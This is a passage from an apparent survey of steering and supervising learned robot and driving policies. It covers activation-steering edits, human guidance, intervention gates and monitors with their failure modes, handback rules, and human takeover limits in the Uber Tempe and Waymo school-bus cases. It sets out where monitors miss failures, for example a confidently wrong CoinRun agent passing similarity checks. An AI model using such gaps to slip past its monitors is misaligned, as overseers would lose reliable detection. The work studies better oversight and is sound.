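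Grant and colleagues redirected π0.5 by recording activations from the last two layers of its action expert during one task and writing them into the same layers during another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. However, the method reproduced only the path, not the goal of reaching an object. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording, a real arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or whatever block was there. The method was also much less reliable on two other models, where the recorded task prevailed 52.1% and 57.0% of the time.

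Unedited policies can make a similar mistake. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes robots that identify the right object but reach for a position memorized in training. Its method checks the gripper's motion relative to the target object and bends the path back towards it. Without retraining, this reached a 74.1% success rate on a set of altered LIBERO tasks, the highest of the models compared.

To change the goal itself, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, edited π0.5 at a much earlier stage, where it processes the instruction. They left the instruction's text unchanged but replaced the internal features of one goal word, such as "stove", with those of another, such as "wooden cabinet". In the best cases, the robot completed the other task in all 20 runs. Adding a difference vector at twice its natural size worked in 8 to 10 of 10 runs.

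Replacing the activations for a goal word worked only through layer 6 if the word gave an object's location, and only through layer 2 if it named the object. When the researchers also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, they could redirect the robot as late as layer 13. By the middle of the network, information about the goal has apparently spread well beyond the goal word's activations.

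Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes in which π0.5 depends on its instruction, so typing the other instruction would have redirected it in nearly every run. Their result helps explain where a goal enters the network, but it doesn't show that the same edit could redirect the policies in Jiang and colleagues' study that ignored new instructions.

### Learning an edit from successes and failures

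Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, don't need to know which word or unit represents the goal. They begin with a frozen policy that succeeds only some of the time in new conditions and look for differences between its successful and failed runs. For π0.5, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the policy on the altered task and record the action expert's activations in up to ten successful and ten failed runs.
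2. Label every step of a successful run as a success. Label the steps of a failed run as failures from the moment the robot's hand leaves the region that the successful runs passed through.
3. For every layer and every planned movement, fit a classifier that estimates the probability of failure as σ(w · x + b), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
4. In each layer, keep the classifier that best separates successes from failures in runs held back from its training. Its weights w become the steering vector v.
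5. When the robot is working, add the vector during the last refinement step:

new x = x + s × α × (|x| / |v|) × v

The sign s is +1 or −1. The factor |x| / |v| scales the push relative to the activation vector x, so at α = 0.1 the push is a tenth as long as x.

Lei and colleagues tested this on 15 LIBERO tasks with a new background or rearranged objects. The table compares its average success rate and computing time per decision with those of other methods.

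| | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Random steering direction | 44.0% | – |
| Generate 16 actions and pick the most promising | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Difference between average activations | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Success improved on 12 of the 15 tasks. For putting a bowl on a plate against a new background, it rose from 32.7% to 96.7%. In another task, the unedited robot often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup after both had been moved. The edited robot usually picked up the soup, and success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. The vectors can therefore correct picking the wrong object as well as grasping poorly.

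On a real robot, the method raised average success in two tasks from 18% to 38%, with 50 trials of each task per condition. On Cosmos Policy, a robot policy based on a video-generating network, it raised success over eight tasks from 35.4% to 55.4%. Using it there required some adaptation, including a choice between two ways of calculating the vector for each task.

These averages apply only to policies that already succeed some of the time. Lei and colleagues chose tasks in which the unedited π0.5 succeeded about 10% to 85% of the time. They left out changes to the instructions and the objects' appearance because the policy almost always failed or almost always succeeded under those changes. Without successful runs, the classifier would have nothing to compare with the failures. The method can make an unreliable skill more reliable, but there is no evidence that it can give a policy a skill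 it lacks.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) provides another example of recovering an existing behaviour. Lowering a navigation model's camera and fitting it with a fisheye lens cut the share of decisions with written reasoning to a quarter. Adding an average activation vector raised that share again, but adding a random vector didn't. The experiment didn't measure whether the model reached its destination.

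RoboIRS also needs many trial runs in the new conditions. After recording up to 20 runs, the researchers tried five strengths with 20 runs each, for a total of about 120 runs per task. Testing the opposite sign could add another 100. At two minutes a run, 120 runs on a real robot would take four hours. This could be worthwhile for a machine that will repeat the same altered task thousands of times, but it is too slow for an operator who has just noticed an obstacle.

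The need to try both signs also makes the method harder to explain. Because w points towards failure, subtracting it should help, but the researchers ended up adding it in six of the 15 simulated tasks and both real ones. These tasks include three of the four with the largest gains. The researchers suggest that the vector tracks a quantity that a policy can have too little or too much of for the task. That is plausible, but it means that the classifier can identify the line along which to push but not which way to push.

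A vector may not even suit another version of the same task. Lei and colleagues made one for a soup task in which the objects had moved, and it lowered success against a new background to 46%, from an average of 59.3% without steering. The robot had confused the soup with butter in one version and with salad dressing in the other. But a vector they made for putting a bowl on a plate against a new background raised success from 62% to 86% when the objects had moved instead. *SteerAct* (2026) also derives its edit from successful and failed runs, but uses the recent history of one internal feature to control the steering during the run.

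### Guidance from a person

A prepared edit runs without further human input, but it can't respond to what only a person present has noticed or wants. Other methods let the user state a preference before a run or guide the robot during it.

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy whose plan a person can change with a sentence. The policy has an explicit map of the steps in a task, such as reaching and grasping, and a separate network that controls the arm, so it isn't a vision-language-action model. If the robot has learned to put a can in the bin and a mug on the shelf, the user can ask for the can to go on the shelf instead. A language model turns the request into rules, and the program removes every path through the map that breaks them.

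The method then checks the recorded demonstrations against the new map and keeps only movements from those that fit, because a logical plan can still be physically impossible. For example, a can gripped from above may not fit under the next shelf. The frozen controller still turns the remaining examples into movements. The robot followed the user's preference in 70.9% of simulated trials and 92.5% of real ones, but it can only recombine behaviour that someone has demonstrated.

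Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, let a person guide the robot while it works. The user draws a line on the camera image, marks a target point or gives a rough direction. A small separate model, trained on 500 recordings from the same robot, turns this into a draft of the next movements. The frozen policy then refines the draft. In the basic version, the program mixes the draft with random noise:

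starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

The policy removes the noise the same way it normally produces an action. At γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 the policy acts alone. The program raises γ with each new batch of movements, so a single drawn line has a strong effect at first and control gradually returns to the policy. This lets the policy complete the person's rough suggestion, whereas a blend averages two finished commands. Even a little noise let the policy change the draft greatly, so Zou and colleagues added a calculation to smooth the handback.

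They tested this with a robot that had learned to put bread in a pot or in either side of a toaster. All three tasks had the same written instruction, so the target couldn't be chosen through the instruction. With guidance, π0.5's average progress on the task rose from 59.6% to between 72.4% and 89.8%, depending on the target. Two other policies improved less. Their movements followed the user's input in 97.1% and 100% of interventions, but their average progress reached only 52% to 71%, because moving the hand in the right direction didn't ensure that the bread ended up in the right place.

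After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress as experienced ones, though they had to intervene more often. In the bread experiment, the robot had already practised all three destinations, so the result is stronger evidence that a person can choose among learned goals than that they can add a new one. The system can't yet control a hand with several fingers.

The method in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) needs even less from the user, who presses one of six direction keys. The policy, π0-FAST, generates each short movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence. The first tokens describe the broad movement and the later ones add detail. The program converts the user's chosen direction into tokens and puts the first few at the start of the series.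 The frozen policy then generates the rest, using the camera images and the instruction.

The number of inserted tokens determines how much control the person has. With one token, the robot picked up the block in the chosen direction in 38% of trials. With two or four, it always did, but its path became less direct with more tokens. Inserting the tokens later in the series had less effect, because the policy had already set the broad movement. For two instructions that had made the robot choose the wrong block every time, inserting two tokens towards the correct block raised success to 100%.

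Seven people then used the keys in two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. The second task was to swap two sponges using a spare plate. The policy has no memory of earlier steps and never completed the swap alone, though it averaged 16.7% in partial credit. With a person guiding it, its average rose to 93.8%. The user kept track of which sponge had to go where, while the policy handled the grasping.

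Chan and Kao noticed that the robot closed the drawer gently even though each key commanded a fixed speed. They think direct control with the same keys would probably have slammed it. But they compared steering only with the policy working alone, so the study doesn't show how much the policy's refinements added to what people could have done with the keys alone.

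## Deciding when to intervene

In the key-press experiments, a person watched the robot and stepped in when it went wrong. A good correction is useless if it comes too late, and an unnecessary one can spoil a run that was going well. The gate, which decides when to intervene, can be a person watching, the policy itself, or a monitor, a separate program that checks the policy while it runs.

| Gate | What it observes | What triggers it | How it tends to err |
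|---|---|---|---|
| Watching person | The scene and the machine's movements | The person expects a failure | Reacts late, misses things or is too cautious |
| The policy itself | The probabilities it gives to its possible actions | Low confidence | Stays confident while doing the wrong thing |
| Separate monitor | Observations, activations or the results of actions | A score crosses a threshold | Reacts to harmless novelty and misses danger that looks familiar |

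### A person watching the road

A person supervising a driving policy knows where the car is supposed to go and can often guess what another driver is about to do. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses two examples from MetaDrive to compare a person's decisions with the output of an uncertainty trigger, which signals for help when several networks trained for the same task disagree about the action. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, the person saw a need to intervene, but the trigger didn't activate. On a curve that a better-trained policy could handle, the person let the policy drive, but the trigger signaled for help.

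People also misjudge when to intervene. Xue, An and Yan point out in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that people get tired, may not know the task or controls well, and may see the scene late because of network delays. People can also be too cautious near a hazard. In another MetaDrive example, a trigger trained to imitate human interventions was likely to call for help at a step where the car was safe, probably because it had copied this caution.

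### Asking for help when confidence is low

A policy that asks for help could spare the person from watching all the time, as driverless taxis do when they ask remote staff to confirm what is ahead. The simplest trigger uses probabilities that the policy already computes:

1. Run the trained policy in its training environment and record its confidence at every step, for example the probability of its most likely action.
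2. Choose a percentile of these values as the threshold. At the 20th percentile, the policy was less confident than the threshold in 20% of training steps.
3. In use, ask for help whenever the confidence is below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold for the probability of the policy's most likely action is set at the 20th percentile, which is 0.55. The policy continues if that probability is 0.9, but a probability of 0.4 triggers a request for human help. This rule assumes that the policy will spread probability across several actions in an unfamiliar situation.

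Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, so it learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. They then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, stood in for a human expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the action for that step.

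The researchers tried five measures of confidence:

- the probability of the most likely action;
- the logit of that action, which is the raw score that the network converts into a probability;
- the probability of the action the agent actually chose, which isn't always the most likely one;
- the logit of the chosen action;
- the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when they are spread evenly. For this measure, the agent asks for help when the value is above the threshold.

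With all five measures, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. The measures didn't differ significantly from one another. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin. In training, reaching the wall had meant reaching the coin and ending the level, so standing there with the game still running was probably the least familiar part of the test.

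When the threshold was set at a given percentile, the agent also asked for help in almost exactly that percentage of steps. It would have asked more often if the displaced coin had made the policy less confident overall. The agent was therefore running past the coin about as confidently as it had run through its training levels.

Test drives by Marvi and colleagues showed that low confidence is some indication of danger, but even the most uncertain drives usually went well, so most requests for help on them would have been unnecessary. Uncertainty can also be low in dangerous situations. In a MetaDrive example from Xue and colleagues, the uncertainty measure used to trigger intervention stayed low when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. They explain that a policy's uncertainty about a dangerous region can fall after a few visits, even if the policy hasn't learned to drive safely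 there.

### Looking for unfamiliar observations

An anomaly detector ignores the policy's confidence and measures how unusual its situation is. Trinh and colleagues used one called Deep SVDD, a network f that turns each observation o into a point. Its training pulls the points for familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible around a centre c. The anomaly score is the distance from that centre:

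score = ‖f(o) − c‖²

A score above a given percentile of the scores from training triggered a request for help. The researchers trained one detector on the raw game image and another on the agent's features, the activations in the layer just before its output. The raw-image detector barely improved on the confidence measures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. The feature-based detector did better, but it triggered requests throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

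Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked significantly better than all the confidence measures and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert could guide the agent before it passed the coin.

To find out whether a better gate was possible, the researchers trained two gates directly on the test levels. Each used reinforcement learning to learn when to choose the agent's action and when to choose the expert's. This can't be done in real use, where nobody has the test situations in advance, but it shows how far the other methods fell short. Both gates did far better than every other method, and even outperformed the expert playing alone.

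The gate that used the raw image triggered expert help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% with it absent. The gate that used the agent's features triggered help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to do so near ledges, where the coin often lay in these levels, so that the expert could choose the right jump. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no trigger based only on those features could detect that the coin had moved, whatever its threshold.

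The inference is plausible but a little too strong. Once a gate performed well using a rule about ledges, training did less to make it use a faint trace of the coin. The coin also slightly influenced the similar agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. It is safer to conclude that the features contained too little information about the coin for these gates to use, or contained it in a form they could not use.

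### Tests on more tasks

The study covered one game and one training algorithm. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 19 simulated tasks, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, in the YRC-Bench benchmark. The gate selected the agent or the expert at every step, so it also had to determine when to return control to the agent. Each step of expert control incurred a penalty in the score. The researchers repeated the tests at six penalty levels, the highest of which would cancel the average reward of an expert that was always in control.

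No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 tasks. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more elaborate methods in several tasks. Confidence triggers did better than Deep SVDD in 10 tasks, whereas anomaly detectors did better in the 2024 CoinRun study. Gates trained directly on the test conditions did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 tasks. In 15 tasks, these gates did better when their input included the raw observation than when it included only the policy's features or action probabilities.

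The CoinRun task in YRC-Bench changed the difficulty of the levels, so the poor results aren't specific to the displaced coin. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding who should be in control. The benchmark's experts were programs that responded at once, so its results don't include the delay of waiting for a person.

A monitor can also check whether actions have the effects they had in training. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a policy trained to play Lunar Lander. One of the detectors predicts the next state from the current state and the action, using several networks to generate many predictions, and scores the smallest error:

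score = min ‖actual next state − predicted next state‖²

On an icy road, a detector like this could pick up that the car had turned less than expected from the wheel angle, even if each reading looked normal on its own.

The table shows the best detector for five of the nine faults tested. The ranking score is the probability that a step with the fault gets a higher anomaly score than a normal step at the same point in the run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The delay is the average number of steps between the start of the fault and the alarm, and a delay of 334 means the alarm never came.

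| Fault | Ranking score | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements rescaled | 0.927 | 297 |
| Sensor readings delayed | 0.697 | 323 |
| Only the main engine's effect changed | 0.636 | 334 |

The prediction-based detector was the best in the last three rows and had the highest average ranking score over all nine faults. Yet it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from a set of normal runs, so most faulty steps fell below it, even though they scored higher than comparable normal steps. A lower threshold would raise alarms earlier, but one low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also flag 38% of normal steps on average, the lowest rate of the eight detectors.

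### The cost of false alarms

A gate that makes ten decisions a second with a false-alarm rate of 2% raises 12 false alarms a minute. If a real emergency occurs once an hour, the person gets 720 false alarms for each real emergency. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a false-alarm rate of one in 36,000 decisions.

Requiring two alarms in a row before intervening reduces false interventions. Observations a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, however, so an observation that causes one false alarm is likely to be followed by another that does too. Two false alarms in a row will therefore probably occur more often than if errors were independent, when they would occur in 0.04% of decisions, or about once every four minutes. The second check also delays the response by a tenth of a second.

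Developers of robot monitors often set a false-alarm rate per run instead, for example by choosing a threshold that at most 5% of successful runs should cross. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee behind such a threshold covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), with a 5% target, a monitor that tracked the robot's progress had a false-alarm rate of about 7% in new runs, and one that read the policy's activations had a rate of 26.5% on tasks it hadn't trained on.

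Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable if every alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. They weighted a reset at ten times a typical successful run. One of their policies failed in about 14 of every 100 runs, always by running out of time after 220 steps. Stopping such a run at the very start saves the equivalent of 0.23 resets, while interrupting a run that would have succeeded wastes about 1.24. Catching all 14 failures at the start would therefore save about 3.1 resets, enough to offset only 2.5 false alarms among the 86 successes, a rate of about 3%. Across the two main policies, the highest tolerable rate was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

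Real monitors miss some failures and catch others late, so their limits were lower still. The researchers found no evidence that using any of the tested monitors was better than never intervening with these two policies. On weakened policies that failed more often, one monitor gave a small benefit in three of six evaluations. These figures are specific to robots whose failures only waste time. Many more false alarms are acceptable in a car, because a crash is far worse than an interrupted trip, but only if the response is safe when there is no danger, unlike hard braking in dense traffic.

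Predicting whether help would make a difference can reduce unnecessary alarms. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of past interventions to alert a person when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged robot as it explored and checked the objects it had detected. The study compared the monitor with a rule that raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

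| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored in ten minutes | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People explored most and reported the lowest workload with the learned monitor, even though it alerted them less often than the fixed rule. They could ignore its alerts and made the final decision themselves, so the two gates worked together. People without alerts had to notice every problem while busy with another task, so the results might be closer for someone who only had to watch. The fixed rule's delay was also acceptable only because the robot was slow and could wait for help, whereas a car at 80 km/h travels more than 200 m in ten seconds.

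### How early an alarm has to come

An alarm is useful only if it comes before the last moment at which braking or avoidance still works, with enough time left to respond:

alarm time + response time ≤ last moment at which the response works

In the dry-road braking example, an intervention had to take effect within about 0.66 seconds of the broken-down vehicle appearing. If the operator and the control link together need half a second, the monitor has 0.16 seconds to raise the alarm. At ten decisions a second, this allows one further decision.

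The last moment when intervening can still help depends on what the operator or the backup system can do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured it in simulation by returning to saved points in each run and trying different responses from there, up to 16 times each. One response let the policy continue, while another paused the robot, pulled its arm back and returned control to the policy. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

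For one policy, 14 of 66 failed runs had a recoverable point if the policy continued, compared with 33 if the arm pulled back first. In the 13 runs where both responses could work, pulling back usually extended the time available, by a median of 40 steps. But 32 of the 66 runs had no recoverable point with either response, so even a perfect alarm would have needed a better response. On two weakened policies, pulling back reduced the number of recoverable runs.

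When the response was to let the policy continue, every real monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the recoverable failures it detected. The monitors were not necessarily badly timed. For the policy with 66 failures, an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable runs, because the chance to recover often ended early.

Monitors can learn to give earlier warnings. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network to predict failures from a policy's activations. They dated each failure to the moment when the policy made an obvious mistake or stopped making enough progress to continue without help. For failed runs, they trained the network only on the steps before that moment, because later activations reflect a failure that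 has already happened rather than one that is about to happen. On unseen tasks, the network scored up to 30% better on their measure of early detection than the best previous learned method.

One method sets its alarm threshold to meet two targets at once, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected in time. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the cases where it had certified a threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier methods. Despite this large improvement, an operator still can't rely on the stated false-alarm rate in a new situation.

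Several monitors may work better than one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a check for sudden inconsistencies in the policy's movements with a slower check on its progress through the task. Together, they allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than either check alone. For example, a progress check could catch a robot that moves smoothly but is no longer advancing the task, which a check for erratic movement would miss.

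### Returning control to the policy

A gate also has to decide when the policy can take over again. Cai and colleagues return control when the policy's proposed action is close enough to what the person is doing:

‖policy action − human action‖² ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the gate allows. During a recovery, the operator may make a movement that the policy would never produce, such as backing away from an obstacle. The operator's and policy's actions can then differ by more than ε until long after the machine is safe. They can also briefly come within ε of each other by chance while the machine is still in an unfamiliar position.

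Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, base the decision on whether both the state and the proposed action are close to those in successful demonstrations. Their system, published in August 2026, controls a two-armed robot whose policy learned by imitation. At each check, it compares the current camera images and the policy's next 40 planned actions with recorded examples. The policy passes the check if

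visual similarity ≥ similarity threshold, and action difference ≤ difference threshold

While the policy is in control, the system compares its proposals mainly with examples from the current stage of the task. The person takes over after two failed checks in a row. The policy then keeps generating proposals without carrying them out. The system compares these with examples from every stage, because the person may have completed or undone part of the task. Control returns to the policy after two passed checks in a row.

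The thresholds come from successful demonstrations that the policy didn't train on. For a takeover, a check fails if the similarity is in the lowest 5% for those demonstrations or the action difference is in the highest 5%. For handback, both cutoffs are 30%, so the policy has to match the demonstrations more closely to regain control than to keep it. This gap helps prevent control from switching back and forth when the scores are close to a threshold.

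Tang and Zhi tested the system on opening the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 cm, which made the policy miss its grasp, and in ten others they left everything in place. They compared the system with two earlier methods, LazyDAgger, which uses the difference between the policy's action and the operator's, and RND-DAgger, which uses the novelty of the state. The table also shows the results when they removed either half of the check. The handback column counts only runs in which the takeover was correct.

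| | Correct takeovers | Correct handbacks | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Without the visual check | 0% | – | 0% |
| Without the action check | 90% | 56% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, longer wait before handback | 80% | 75% | 90% |

Without the visual check, the system never detected that the box had moved, because the policy still proposed ordinary lid-opening movements. Without the action check, it sometimes returned control to the policy when the scene looked right again but the policy's next movements were still wrong. LazyDAgger left the operator in control because the operator's recovery movements kept differing from the policy's proposals. RND-DAgger used the same novelty threshold to give the operator control and to return it to the policy, so a small rise in the score after the policy regained control could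 immediately give it back to the operator.

The same principle could apply to a car after an emergency lane change. The policy would regain control only once the car's position and the policy's proposed steering and speed all matched those seen in successful driving.

The lid test is small, though, and Tang and Zhi counted a takeover as correct up to three seconds after the failed grasp. A delay that long does little harm with a box lid, but a car about to crash would need a much faster takeover. While the policy is in control, the system checks it five times a second, so two failed checks in a row take at least 0.2 seconds, which is longer than the 0.16 seconds available in the braking example.

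Similarity to past success is also weak evidence that the policy is pursuing the right goal. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the right and misses a displaced coin would match the actions in nearly every successful training run, and the image would differ by only a few pixels, so a check on actions and a check on images could both pass.

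## What limits the human operator

A timely request for help can still fail because the person who receives it may be looking away, react too slowly, misread the scene or have too many other machines to help. The best-documented cases involve road vehicles. Commercial driverless cars combine learned networks with maps, hand-written rules and separate safety systems, rather than running a single reinforcement-learning policy, and the companies publish little about how these parts interact. Although the cars' failures are therefore weak evidence about learned policies, they are good evidence about what a person can and can't contribute.

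### Taking over in time

In the simplest arrangement, the operator sits in the driver's seat, ready to take the wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people need to do this. The average was 2.72 seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations, after an alert they could hear or feel, and if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or doing something else that took their eyes off the road.

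In the earlier braking example, a car at 80 km/h would travel 60 m during the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so it would hit the vehicle 50 m ahead before the driver touched the controls. Even the shortest average in the 129 studies was slightly longer than the 0.66 seconds available in that example. Takeover time measures only how long the first response takes, and that response may be wrong. People in an experiment also usually expect something to happen, whereas a person supervising a good policy may sit through many uneventful hours first.

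On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s before | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
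| 2.6 s before | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s before | The software predicts a collision and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 s before | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s before | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

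Uber had added the one-second pause before braking so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The operator was supposed to be able to step in during that second, but the alert sounded only when it was over. The software then slowed the car gently, because it was designed to use maximum braking only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

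The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it would have needed 28 m to stop, so an operator could have started braking as late as 1.4 seconds before the impact and still avoided the crash. By the time the software predicted a collision, it was slightly too late to stop, but immediate hard braking would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 30 km/h.

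The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the actual operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators. Managers could review recordings of them at work but rarely did, and Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Uber had also removed or delayed several automatic defences because it assumed a person would be watching, but it did not make sure of this.

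### Help over a network

Most driverless taxis carry no operator. They rely on remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice while the car drives itself. In the gate notation, g stays at 0 and the person changes only the input.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is the fullest public account of remote agents' work and draws on replies from seven companies. The agents generally approve a plan, clarify something or offer guidance, and don't control the steering or brakes. Tesla is an exception because its agents can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

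The report compares the companies' latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. The figures are one-way, and a dash means the report gives no number.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
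| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

An answer takes longer than any of these figures, because the signal has to go both ways and the agent has to think in between:

total delay = latency to the agent + time to decide + latency back

Sending the picture to one of Waymo's overseas agents and the answer back takes half a second, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 11 m. With an agent in the US, it takes 0.3 seconds, and the car travels about 7 m. If either agent needs five seconds to look at the picture and answer, the car travels another 111 m. Moving every agent to the US would therefore save 0.2 seconds out of more than five.

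Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves almost 7 m at 80 km/h but only 1.3 m at Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h), so the speed limit removes much of the danger. For remote assistance, the office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe latency. The acceptable delay depends largely on whether the car can wait. A ten-second delay does little harm if the car is stationary, but no remote agent could have answered a question in time to prevent the Tempe crash.

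Several companies said their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help. The objection is fair for a car in a closed freeway lane where people are working, but less so for one on a quiet street with space at the kerb.

The report also criticizes the choice of remote agents. Half of Waymo's agents are overseas, some of them in the Philippines, and must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies uses overseas agents. Motional exempts a few agents from its licence requirement because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. Waymo argued that network quality matters more than distance, but its own figures show that overseas connections add 100 milliseconds of delay each way. Knowledge of the local rules may matter more than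 that delay. For example, an agent who has never driven in the United States may not know that drivers coming towards a stopped school bus may have to stop too.

### The wrong answer in Austin

The clearest documented mistake by a remote agent involved a school bus, and the agent was in Michigan. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events, mainly from the cameras on the bus.

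At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which under Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. The first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo car coming the other way.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The remote agent replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by another car. Nobody was hurt. The findings were still preliminary in September 2026, and no final report appears to have followed.

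Up to that point, the car had acted correctly without help. It detected that it might have to stop, stopped, and sent the human operator a sensible question while it was safe to wait. The gate worked as intended, but the operator's answer led the car to commit a traffic violation.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation is very likely. Waymo's looser licence rule applies to its overseas agents, and an ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter because the bus had been standing there long enough for four cars to pass it. A frozen or blurred picture could have misled the agent, or the agent may have looked carelessly. The mistake was not unique to remote work, since five human drivers passed the same bus, most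 of them presumably with a better view than any camera could provide.

Zoox had told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, and Waymo had told him that its system can reject an agent's suggestion. In Austin, the safeguard against bad guidance either didn't exist for this kind of question or didn't work. A system that asks a person because it is unsure has reason to accept the answer, but it can still take its own evidence into account.

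Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. Both figures are assumptions. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

odds = (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

After a "No" from a fairly reliable agent, there would still be about a 32% chance that children were getting on the bus. If agents were right 99% of the time, the chance would be about 8%. Staying put takes perhaps a minute, so in either case the car should wait or ask again.

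A second agent could check every answer that allows a car to proceed past a possible danger. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong in one case in 400. But two people looking at the same blurred picture are likely to make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. The check also takes twice as much agent time.

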